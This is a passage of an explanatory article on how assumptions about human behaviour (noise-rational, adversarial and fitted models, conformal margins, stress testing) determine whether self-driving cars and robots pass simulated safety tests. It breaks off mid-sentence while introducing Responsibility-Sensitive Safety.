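# How assumptions about human behaviour decide which automated agents pass safety tests

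## How a model of human behaviour enters a safety test

Self-driving cars, household robots and AI assistants work among people, and their safety depends partly on what those people do. A car that stops in time for a pedestrian who waits for a wide gap in the traffic may hit one who runs out. Engineers therefore test such a machine with a *human model*, a rule or program that stands in for a person. It may be a single rule, such as "nobody steps out less than three seconds ahead of a car", or a large neural network trained on recordings of traffic. In a test of an AI assistant, it is usually a second language model that plays the user. Someone has to choose the human model, and the same machine can pass with one and fail with another.

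### The parts of a test

A safety test evaluates an agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A car's policy turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. The test runs in a *simulator*, a program that tracks a small world (the road, the vehicles, the people and their speeds) and moves it forward in short steps. Road testing alone would take too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on German fatality figures, that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove an automated car about twice as good as human-driven ones.

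The last part of the test is a pass criterion. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as a safety property, a statement that some bad event will not happen, and counts any violation as a failure. The survey uses the term "disturbance" for anything in the system's surroundings that might cause it to fail, including simulated people. In the survey's account, testers deem a system safe if an adequate search through the possible disturbances finds no failure, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold.

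Searching for failures and estimating their probability both require a model of human behaviour. A search needs a list of things people might do, and it cannot find a failure that depends on an action missing from the list. Estimating the probability of failure also requires a likelihood for each action, because the estimate combines the probabilities of all the courses of events that end in a violation. Suppose every failure of a certain car involves someone running into the road. If the tester halves the assumed frequency of running, the car's estimated failure probability also halves, even though the car is unchanged. Corso and colleagues point out that the requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians concerns both the vehicle and the pedestrians, so the test has to cover the two together.

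### Measuring an encounter at a crossing

Road crossing is a convenient case because the pedestrian's main choice is simple (go or wait) and researchers can measure it in seconds. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) use the driving simulator CARLA to simulate one car approaching one pedestrian at 30 km/h at a zebra crossing without signals.

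*Time to arrival* (TTA) is the number of seconds until the approaching vehicle reaches the crossing point. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, a car 50 metres away has a TTA of 6 seconds. The researchers started their encounters at TTAs of 6, 10, 14 and 18 seconds. The simulated pedestrians began two metres back from the kerb and spent part of that time reaching it, so these TTAs are not directly comparable with those from studies in which people decide at the kerb.

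*Gap acceptance* is a pedestrian's decision to cross before an approaching vehicle rather than wait. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several regular findings about it. People accept more gaps as the vehicle's time to arrival (TTA) grows, and they accept shorter gaps after a long wait. Some studies also find that, at equal TTA, people cross more readily in front of a faster car, perhaps because they judge partly by distance and the faster car is farther away.

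*Post-encroachment time* (PET) measures how close the encounter came to a collision. It is the number of seconds between one road user leaving the conflict point, where their paths intersect, and the other reaching it. A pedestrian who clears the car's path one second before the car gets there has a PET of one second. A very long PET doesn't prove good driving, since the car may have braked far too early. To pass in the zebra-crossing study, the car therefore had to achieve a PET of at least 1.5 seconds and brake no harder than 2.5 m/s², a common limit for passenger comfort. The researchers tuned one number in the car's policy, the distance at which it begins an emergency stop. They looked for the setting that lost the least travel time among those that met both conditions in every scenario.

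Their test was *closed-loop*, meaning that the agent's actions change what happens next in the simulation. When the car slows, the pedestrian sees this and starts to cross, and the car has to respond. The alternative is *log replay*, in which simulated road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. If a woman in the recording crossed just behind a passing car, and the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the simulated woman may walk into its side. In their survey of driver models, Wang and colleagues call such predefined paths simple but unrealistic. A closed-loop test avoids this problem but relies more heavily on the human model, which has to produce believable reactions to a car that nobody in the recordings encountered.

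### Three places for a human model

An automated agent can contain a model of human behaviour, which it uses to predict what people will do. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) describe robots that infer a person's goal or state of attention from movement, and others that forecast how a person will respond to the robot's next action. Real drivers sometimes react late and brake hard. They warn that an automated car may not drive defensively enough if its model of other drivers is too benign.

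The same model can also serve in the test, as the other party. If the simulated pedestrian is benign, a careless car passes. If the developers use one model in both the car and the test, the simulated people behave exactly as the car's model predicts, so the test cannot reveal that the predictions are wrong. This problem is worst in rare, high-stakes conflicts. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, a report on a research workshop, Cornelisse (2025) writes that the field has become quite good at modelling ordinary driving, but that these conflicts remain hard to model, probably because the data are sparse and sensitive and people respond to danger in very different ways.

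Finally, a human model can set the pass mark, so that the machine has to match the modelled human. Some vehicle rules contain such a model, called a *reference driver*. A crash in California shows how much the choice of reference driver matters.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when the child crossed quickly between two vehicles in a queue, and that the child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the car's speed at contact below 6 mph. Using the company's own peer-reviewed model, it estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

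The car did well against that driver. But the comparison places the human in the situation the car was already in, at the car's speed, so it measures only reactions. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted beforehand to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, took up the same point in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opens an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school. A car can therefore brake better than an attentive driver would and still be less cautious than a careful driver. The investigators' preliminary report, from March 2026, left the probable cause open.

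### What "irrational" covers

Much of the argument over human models concerns how people fall short of the best choice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) defines irrationality formally, with a person's goal written as a score for each outcome. A person is irrational if, for at least one possible goal, their way of turning goals into actions earns a lower expected score than the best available way. This definition covers several quite different kinds of behaviour.

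Random error is the mildest departure from rational behaviour. A pedestrian usually picks a sensible gap in traffic but occasionally picks a poor one, with no pattern to the mistakes. The noise-rational model represents this by making better options exponentially more likely to be chosen. A single number, the *rationality coefficient* (β), sets how strongly the modelled person favours better options. At zero, the person chooses at random.

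Systematic bias pushes people's judgements in the same direction every time. Chan and colleagues give optimism, the illusion of control over chance events, loss aversion and short-sightedness as examples. An optimist at the kerb keeps expecting cars to slow down, and watching the optimist for longer does not average the mistake away, as it would a random error. In simulations, a robot that treated biased people's mistakes as random noise sometimes did worse at working out their goals than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

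Limited perception can also lead people who choose well given what they see to get a worse result than someone who sees better. For example, a car at dusk may look farther away than it is, or a van may hide it.

People can also seem irrational because the modeller has their goals wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner keeps pushing its arm down, wanting it to carry cups close to the table. The designers never included height above the table among the things an owner might care about, so no goal on the robot's list explains the pushes, and they look like noise. The paper proposes that the robot estimate β along with the goal. If β is low for every goal, the list is probably missing something. Bobu and colleagues concede that this can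 fail because, with a rich enough list, some wrong goal will explain any single push fairly well, and the robot will attribute the rest to slight noise. A mismatch between the human model and the people it represents is called *misspecification*.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour is not enough to determine what a person wants. They split a person into a goal and a planner that turns the goal into actions. Any behaviour then fits a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, paired with the goal of doing exactly what the person did, and it fits equally well a planner that always takes the lowest-scoring action, paired with the opposite goal. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these absurd pairs, because they are among the simplest. The modeller therefore has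 to assume something about what people want or how well they plan.

This is a practical problem for road tests. A man who steps out two seconds ahead of a car may have misjudged its speed, or he may have judged it correctly and be counting on the driver to brake. The recording would be the same in both cases. If the car were replaced with one that would visibly not give way, he would still step out if he had misjudged the speed, but would stay on the kerb if he had been counting on the driver to brake.

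### Two policies at one crossing

In this invented example with round figures, a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). The brakes take effect half a second after a pedestrian's first step, then slow the car at 7 m/s². The car travels 4.2 metres during the delay and about 5 metres while braking (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). It therefore needs about 9.1 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at full speed, so it cannot avoid a pedestrian who steps into its path less than 1.1 seconds before it would reach them at that speed.

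Policy A holds 30 km/h and brakes only when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Policy B slows for anyone standing at the kerb, early enough that it can always stop before the crossing, and drives on when the kerb is clear. A policy passes the test if nobody gets hurt.

Under the first assumption, pedestrians never accept a gap under 3 seconds, so the car is at least 25 metres away when one steps out. Policy A passes because it stops with about 16 metres to spare. Even gentle braking of 1.7 m/s² would stop the car in time.

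If the test instead assumes that a pedestrian may step out at any moment, one could do so at a TTA of 0.8 seconds, when the car is 6.7 metres away. The car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 21 km/h. Policy A now fails, although its code has not changed. Policy B passes under both assumptions but adds some delay.

The delay under Policy B also depends on whether people change their behaviour once they learn that the car always yields. Pedestrians who used to wait for a gap might walk straight out, and others might stop using the traffic lights up the road. If each stop delays the car by 8 seconds, ten people crossing one after another delay it by 80 seconds. If a new person always reaches the kerb before the previous one is across, the car never moves again. Policy B still meets the criterion, since a stationary car hurts nobody, but it would fail any criterion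 that also capped delay.

The pass criterion and the human model also interact. If the test includes the comfort limit of 2.5 m/s² from the zebra-crossing study, Policy A needs 18 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of warning. With pedestrians who accept gaps as short as 2 seconds, it would avoid every collision but fail the test because it would exceed the comfort limit.

### Five views of what to assume

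Researchers have defended five answers to how the simulated pedestrian at that kerb should behave. On the noise-rational view, people choose well with some random error, so they accept very short gaps only rarely. On the adversarial view, a test should use the worst a person might plausibly do, and Policy A does badly under such a test. Those who prefer a fitted model want simulated people to do what recordings show, whatever the reason. In a cognitive model, mistakes result from limits on how well people see, judge and move. In a strategic model, people anticipate the car's policy and choose their best response to it, and Policy B fails. Researchers disagree about whether the assumed behaviour must be likely or merely possible, whether errors are random or have causes that a modeller can work out in advance, whether recordings of people among human drivers can show how people will act around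 machines, and whether human behaviour changes when the policy does.

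## The view that people choose well, with random error

A tester who wants to simulate a woman at the kerb may know little about her except that she wants to get across quickly and unhurt. For the noise-rational model, that is nearly enough. The model scores each thing she could do by how well it serves her goal, and gives better actions a higher probability:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*βQ*(*a*))

Here *a* is an action, such as waiting or stepping out, and P(*a*) is the probability that she takes it. *Q*(*a*) is its score, meaning how well things will turn out for her if she does *a* now and acts sensibly afterwards. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power in brackets, so each extra unit of *βQ* makes an action 2.72 times as likely relative to the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the modeller gets actual probabilities by dividing each action's exp(*βQ*) by the total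 for all available actions. The rationality coefficient, *β*, scales the differences between the scores.

Only the product of *β* and *Q* enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling *β*. A value of *β* is therefore meaningful only with its scores, and a modeller can't carry it over from a study of walking to one of driving.

### What a goal and a number can do

Designers need very little to use this model. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a robot that shares a room with someone walking to a known spot. They add the length of each step to the distance remaining after it, and the score is the negative of that total, so a step straight towards the spot scores best and a step directly away from it scores worst. The designers need no recordings of people in that room,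 and if the destination moves, they change its coordinates and recalculate.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) see the need for less data as the noise-rational model's main advantage over imitation learning. Imitation learning trains a program to copy recorded behaviour, and it needs a lot of data from the setting where the program will run. A noise-rational model can make accurate predictions in a new setting without much data, provided that people there act close to the best they could.

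This view also suits safety tests because it gives every action a probability above zero. The simulated woman will therefore occasionally step out in front of the car, and testers can use the formula to calculate how often. The formula also works in reverse. When someone sets off across a shop, a robot can use their direction to calculate which destinations would make that first step likely.

Supporters don't claim that the model is true. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared goal-based models of drivers with black-box learning. They write that a robot's assumptions about how people think will inevitably be wrong in practice. How much this matters depends on how wrong the assumptions are and whether the errors fall where a safety test is sensitive to them.

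### How β settles a rare event

A safety test is most sensitive to the actions that the formula makes rare. Suppose the woman at the kerb can wait, which scores 0, or step out in front of the car, which scores −5. The probability that she steps out is exp(−5*β*) divided by 1 + exp(−5*β*). At *β* = 1 this is about 0.7%, or 1 in 150. At *β* = 2 it is about 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000. Suppose also that the car cannot stop for her, and passes the test only if she steps out in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The car fails at *β* = 1 and passes at *β* = 2, with the threshold at about *β* = 1.38.

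Researchers cannot observe *β* directly, so they estimate it from common choices and use the formula to extrapolate to rare ones. When two options are one unit apart, such as two gaps that are both safe, people take the worse one 21% of the time at *β* = 1.3 and 19% of the time at *β* = 1.45. Telling those rates apart with any confidence would take more than a thousand observed choices. Yet the probability of stepping out is 0.15% at *β* = 1.3 and 0.07% at *β* = 1.45, which are on opposite sides of the limit. The extrapolation also assumes that the exponential shape holds from everyday choices to near-suicidal ones.

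The result also depends on how often the simulated woman decides whether to step out, and the modeller cannot infer the right frequency from her goal or *β*. With *β* = 2 and a single decision per encounter, she steps out once in 22,000 encounters. If she instead decides ten times a second for five seconds, she makes 50 decisions and steps out in 0.23% of encounters, more than twice the limit.

In this example, setting *β* too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, because the simulated people then choose more consistently than real people do. A similar problem affects robots that learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and a study with real people, that overestimating human rationality can badly damage what the robot learns.

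### Estimating β while watching someone

Fisac and colleagues accept that no fixed *β* will suit everyone, so they have the robot estimate it while it operates. They treat *β* as a measure of how much the robot should trust its model. A low *β* may only mean that the model is missing something, as with the household robot whose owner kept pushing its arm down.

The robot starts by assigning a probability to each of about ten values of *β*. Each time it measures the person's movement, it calculates how probable that movement was under each value and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. It then predicts the person's position step by step under every value and averages the predictions, weighted by the probability of each value. The predicted positions are concentrated towards the destination when *β* is high and spread widely when it is low. Between measurements, the robot makes the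 probabilities of the values slightly more equal, so that old observations count for less. The planner rejects any point on the robot's route where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%.

In an invented example, *β* can only be 0.2 or 3, both values are equally likely at first, and a sidestep scores one unit less than a step ahead. The chance of a sidestep is 45% if *β* is 0.2 and 5% if it is 3, so the robot initially predicts a sidestep with 25% probability. If the person then sidesteps, the probability that *β* is 0.2 rises from 50% to 90%, and the predicted chance of another sidestep rises to 41%. If the person had instead taken three steps straight ahead, the predicted chance of a sidestep would have fallen from 25% to 11%.

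To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and flew a simulated drone past the recordings. When people walked straight to a destination on the drone's list, inferring *β* worked about as well as fixing it at 0.05 or at 10. In another set-up, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that inferred *β* almost always kept a safe distance and finished sooner, while the drones with fixed values came closer to the person. When people headed for a destination that was missing from the list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred *β* was several seconds faster.

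These were log replays, so the walkers could not react to the drone. Another limit is that the method widens its predictions only after it detects a deviation. A man who stands still at the kerb and then runs gives no warning in his earlier movement, and the car in the earlier example needs 1.1 seconds to stop.

Until recently the calculation was also slow, which limited its use to slow robots and at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) sped it up in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* by using a graphics processor to follow 8,192 simulated copies of each person, each with its own sampled goal and *β*. Their program can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, it made 11 updates a second.

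Their robot was at first too cautious among several people, because the predicted positions filled most of the free floor. The team solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. That may be reasonable indoors, but at a kerb the predictions would miss the man who stands and then runs. Lu and colleagues also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also often adjusted their walking to the robot, which complicated the predictions.

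### What counts as a separate option

The formula divides by a total over all the actions, so its predictions depend on how the modeller lists them. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. A walker can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two paths are equally good, so the model gives each 50%. The modeller then adds two more paths on the right, almost the same as the one already there. The model now gives each of the four paths 25%, so the prediction for "left" is halved, although the walker and the obstacle have not changed. The paper traces the fault to the model's origins in theories of choice among distinct options. Paths through space form a continuum, and one side may have many more of them than the other.

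They checked this in an online study. When participants saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw one path on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. The noise-rational model had predicted 23%. Their revised model, LESS, divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are, so three near-copies count roughly as one. It predicted 47.5%, and the difference from the observed 41% could be due to chance.

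This is fairly good evidence of the flaw, though choosing a path on a drawn grid is very different from walking. The repair also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which features make two paths similar, and LESS gave less consistent answers than the ordinary formula when Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 12 people teaching a robot arm.

The same flaw can turn a pass into a fail in the kerb example. With two options and *β* = 2, stepping out had a probability of 0.005%. Suppose the modeller splits stepping out into 25 variants, five speeds in each of five directions, all of them 5 units worse than waiting. Their combined probability is 0.11%, which exceeds the 1-in-1,000 limit. That much detail is realistic, since the predictor Lu's team built uses 96 combinations of speed and direction.

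A model's list of a person's options can also include some that the person never had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) discusses a shopper who had no way to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that overlooks this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, such a mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite of the person's real goal. Likewise, if a parked van hides an approaching car, a pedestrian who steps out didn't have the option of seeing the car and waiting. A model that includes that option will wrongly infer that he likes taking risks.

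### Wrong scores and biased people

Designers often learn the scores from recordings by searching for the goal that best explains what people did. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) checks one such model against real traffic. The model came from an interaction-aware controller, a program that plans a car's moves partly by predicting how other drivers will respond to them. It scores driving on speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and distance from other vehicles. A fitting procedure finds the weights for these features that best explain a recorded manoeuvre, with some allowance for imperfect driving.

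The researchers tried to fit a simulated driver to each of 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed above German motorways, but the procedure failed on 41% of them. They put the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers back into the scenes they had been fitted to and gave them the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Only 40.2% changed lanes, although all the real drivers had. Another 26.7% crashed, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed behind the vehicle in front. Those that did change lanes did so later than the real drivers, with an average gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds.

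Many of the crashes resulted from the penalty for being near another vehicle. The penalty covered a zone of fixed size, and real drivers often entered that zone as they changed lanes. The fitting procedure could match this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. With that weight, the simulated driver gained nothing by changing lanes, so it stayed in its lane and eventually hit the vehicle in front.

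A defender of the noise-rational model could fairly reply that the study did not test random error, because the simulated drivers always took the highest-scoring action. They also planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, which was too short for overtaking to improve their scores. The problem was in the scores and the planning. But the model's predictions still depend on specifying the right goal, and Siebinga and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to validate this kind of model on natural traffic for use in such controllers.

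Even with the right scores, people's errors may not be random. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot watched biased people act in small artificial decision problems and estimated which of 64 possible goals each person had. The robot used either the correct model of the person's bias or a default, the noise-rational model with *β* = 10. Switching to the default worsened the robot's estimates far more than any difference between one bias and another. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a bigger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The default model implies that she would do this only if the small reward were worth nearly as much to her as the big one.

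A robot with the correct model of people's biases could infer what some biased people wanted more easily than what perfectly rational people wanted, because the biased people's behaviour varied more with their goals. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the default model.

Several replies try to keep the formula and limit the damage:

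- **Bounded errors.** Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias can produce an arbitrarily large mistake about someone's goal if an adversary designs the bias. Under assumptions that they consider reasonable, however, the mistake grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so gradual improvements to the model pay off.
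- **A fitted *β*.** *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that fitting *β* to human data improves learning even when people have systematic biases.
- **A variable *β*.** *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. It proposes a lower *β* wherever a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted the choice, so that the choice counts for less.
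- **Consistent errors.** The ordinary formula draws a new error at every step, so a person's mistakes never form a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies. A person who has drifted left twice is then likely to do so again, and the program picks this up within a single episode. It predicted people as well as imitation-learned models did, with far less data.

The last of these most directly addresses the objection that human error is systematic. But all four concern how well a program learns goals or predicts behaviour in general. A model could do both well and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about how often people run into the road.

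### Risks smaller than 1 in 1,000

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) note in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that a car with a 99.9% probability of being safe in every 10-second stretch will have a safety violation about every three hours. From US road statistics, they estimate that human drivers have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of a violation per stretch, and they argue that automated cars need to reach 1 in 100 million. The smallest risk limit they found in published work with noise-rational models was 1 in 100.

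They tested the common ways of modelling uncertainty on the same collection of German motorway recordings that Siebinga's team later used. The conditions favoured the models, because every test drive had close matches in the training data and the models received each driver's target lane in advance. In this setting, where the score depends on how far a car departs from the expected path, the noise-rational model reduces to a Gaussian, or bell curve. It was roughly right for events as rare as 1 in 100 but highly inaccurate for rarer ones. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. Bell curves poorly describe real drivers, who nearly always keep to their lane but very occasionally swerve out of it.

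The result applies to one choice of score, and a defender could pick another that gives rare events a different probability. But checking the new probabilities would require observing enough of those events, which is just as hard for methods that assume no shape for the distribution. Cheng and colleagues also tried drawing boundaries that enclosed a chosen share of the recorded drives, and the data they needed grew in inverse proportion to the risk limit. At a limit of 1 in 100 million, the trend implies trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion in 2018. Adding a second predictor as a backup would not help either, because two predictions of the same person are likely to fail together, unlike two sensors, which may fail independently.

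Much recent work avoids assumptions about the shape of human error by using *conformal prediction*. The tester runs a predictor on *K* fresh encounters, records its error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a risk limit *ε*, the safety margin is the error at rank (*K* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. If the next encounter comes from the same conditions, its error will stay within that margin with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, whether or not people are rational. If the rank is higher than *K*, the margin is infinite. A finite margin therefore requires at least 999 encounters for a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, and almost 100 million for a limit of 1 in 100 million.

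*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that conditions do not stay the same when a vehicle adopts wider margins. The vehicle moves differently, so others respond differently, and the old errors no longer apply. In simulated encounters between three vehicles that all used such margins, 40.4% of the true positions fell outside the margins after a single calibration with a target of 10%. In a two-vehicle version with a target of 15%, only 0.3% fell outside, and the excessive caution sometimes left the vehicles deadlocked.

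Repeating the calibration over four rounds, with the predictor retrained each time, lowered the three-vehicle figure to 7.1%. The proof that the rounds converge assumes that each change in the margins causes a smaller change in the next round. The other road users in Binny and Dixit's work were also programs, and real people might react more strongly.

*CoCoNav* (2026) addresses the same problem for robots in crowds, where prediction errors change with the people around the robot. Its method continuously recalibrates the margin as the robot moves. This should help with gradual changes in a crowd, but a margin that grows in response to an error grows too late to protect the person whose movement was mispredicted.

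Cheng and colleagues conclude, more radically, that a safety guarantee should not treat human behaviour purely as a random process. They would combine learned predictions with rules that people are assumed always to follow. For example, a driver who has pretended to yield to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. Such a rule excludes the worst cases by assumption, so the tester need not count them. The tester then has to decide which actions are possible, using either rules like this or a *reachable set*, the places a person could physically get to in the time available.

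## The view that a test should assume the worst a person might do

A tester can check whether a person could do anything that would make a self-driving car hit them. If no action would, the car is safe around both careful and careless people, and the tester doesn't have to estimate how often someone runs into the road. An *adversarial model* is a human model built, or found by searching, to make the tested policy fail.

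One argument for assuming the worst is that ordinary crossings seldom hurt anyone, and much of the danger comes from behaviour so odd that a designer would hardly think of it. Muktadir (2024), in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*, sorts dangerous pedestrians into types, with examples from video. In one, an adult pulls children across a two-lane road on a sledge and reaches the far side before noticing that they fell off in the first lane. Nobody knows how often such things happen, and Cheng and colleagues' tests on motorway drivers suggest that the usual formulas would not give a reliable estimate. There is also a moral argument that if a car is safe only when pedestrians behave sensibly, part of the responsibility for safety falls on them, including on six-year-olds.

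### Working backwards from a collision

The most thorough worst-case method works backward from collisions. It defines a *state* as the positions and speeds of the car and the person together. It starts with the states that are collisions, then adds those from which the person can cause a collision one time step later, whatever the car does. Next it adds the states from which the person can force the car into one of those already included, and it repeats this for a few seconds' worth of steps. The result is the *backward reachable set*, which contains every state from which some human action forces a collision, so a car that stays outside it can always escape.

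Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, describe the calculation as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. In simplified form, each state gets a value:

*V*(*x*) = max (robot) min (person) min (time) *ℓ*

Here *ℓ* is the margin between the robot and the person, which is zero or less in a collision. *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that will occur from state *x* if the robot does its best to keep the margin large and the person does their best to shrink it. The unsafe set is all states where *V*(*x*) is zero or less. Engineers can build this set into a *safety monitor*, a program that lets the car's ordinary planner drive until the car reaches the edge of the set, then takes over the steering and brakes.

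In the earlier crossing example, suppose the pedestrian at the kerb could be in the car's path at any instant. The car is then in the unsafe set whenever it is closer to the pedestrian than its stopping distance, which is 9.1 metres at 30 km/h, 5.0 metres at 20 km/h and 1.9 metres at 10 km/h. Under Policy A, the car enters the set every time it passes someone at the kerb, while under Policy B it slows down early enough to stay out.

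The *forward reachable set* is simpler to calculate. It covers everywhere the person could get to in the time available, and the car plans a path that avoids all of it. Tian and colleagues point out that this makes the car more cautious than it needs to be, because the calculation ignores the car's ability to react later.

Both calculations take a lot of computation. The standard method divides the possible states into a grid, and the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities tracked. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) puts the usual limit at about six, and Tian's team needed five for just two cars. Nakamura and Bansal trained a neural network that handles 14 and checks for a possible collision in about 4 milliseconds, but a network only approximates the true set, which weakens the guarantee. Both teams also assume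 that the robot knows exactly where everyone is, so the guarantee doesn't cover a child behind a van unless the designers treat the hidden space as occupied.

### Searching for a pedestrian who gets hit

The backward reachable set shows what the best possible driver could avoid. To find out what a particular car does, testers can run it in a simulator against a pedestrian who is trying to be hit.

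Yang et al. (2023), in *Suicidal Pedestrian*, trained a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator to collide with a car. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. One version of the pedestrian is rewarded for any collision, and another for colliding at high speed. The pedestrian and car can start anywhere, and the pedestrian roams freely. It exposed wrong decisions by two driving programs that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, also trained a pedestrian to collide. They argue that simulations designed for realistic walking have trouble revealing how a car fails in extreme and unlikely situations.

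Muktadir and Whitehead's adversarial jaywalker (2022) follows written rules instead. It has six states: initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival and finished. Within these states, simulated forces draw the jaywalker towards its destination and push it away from the oncoming vehicle. It can dash out, stop suddenly in the middle of the road or run back the way it came. In his dissertation, Muktadir argues that testers need this kind of control over a simulated pedestrian to reproduce a chosen behaviour exactly. This helps engineers check whether a software change has fixed a fault.

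Wang and colleagues, who used the jaywalker in their zebra-crossing study, object that its movements are physically possible but that people might not make them. They also criticise many adversarial scenarios for putting difficulty before realism. Some of the collisions may also be unavoidable. If a pedestrian jumps out 0.3 seconds ahead of a car, every car fails, and the tester cannot tell good cars from bad. The backward reachable set partly solves this problem. If a run starts outside the set and still ends in a collision, a better driver could have avoided it, so the tester can count it against the car.

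Some generated scenarios do expose weaknesses in real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of an automated car on a closed road, with layouts similar to those its program had generated. The car reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs in which a pedestrian emerged from a hidden spot. In 9 of another 15, it failed to change course for a scooter that sped up as the car turned left. The researchers had made the tests easier, for example by limiting the car's speed. These results concern one vehicle and two quite plausible situations, so they provide little evidence about whether it is useful to test cars with a pedestrian who wants to die.

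*Adaptive stress testing* deals with implausibility by looking for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car approaching a crossing where one or two pedestrians want to cross. At each time step, a search program chooses each pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. In the version described in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the program's score depends on how improbable each choice was and on the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Over many runs, the program learns to cause a collision through the most likely sequence of events. In the 2019 tests, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by a tree search, while running the simulator less often.

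Which failure counts as "most likely" depends on a model of what people usually do. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* uses a bell curve centred on zero acceleration and leaves a more realistic pedestrian model to future work. A pedestrian can gain the same speed with one burst of acceleration four standard deviations from the mean, or with four successive steps of one standard deviation each. Under a bell curve, the gradual version is about 400 times as likely (e⁸ divided by e²). The search will therefore favour pedestrians who drift into the road over those who bolt, even though real pedestrians sometimes bolt.

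In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call the need for a known probability model restrictive and learn one from simulation runs. Their model covers sensor errors, which are easier to sample in bulk than pedestrians' decisions. Adaptive stress testing finds more believable failures than assuming a suicidal pedestrian does, but it relies on the probabilities that worst-case testing was supposed to avoid.

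### Assuming the worst, up to a limit

Another compromise is to let people do anything within stated limits on speed and acceleration. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known example. For one car following another, it sets a minimum gap:

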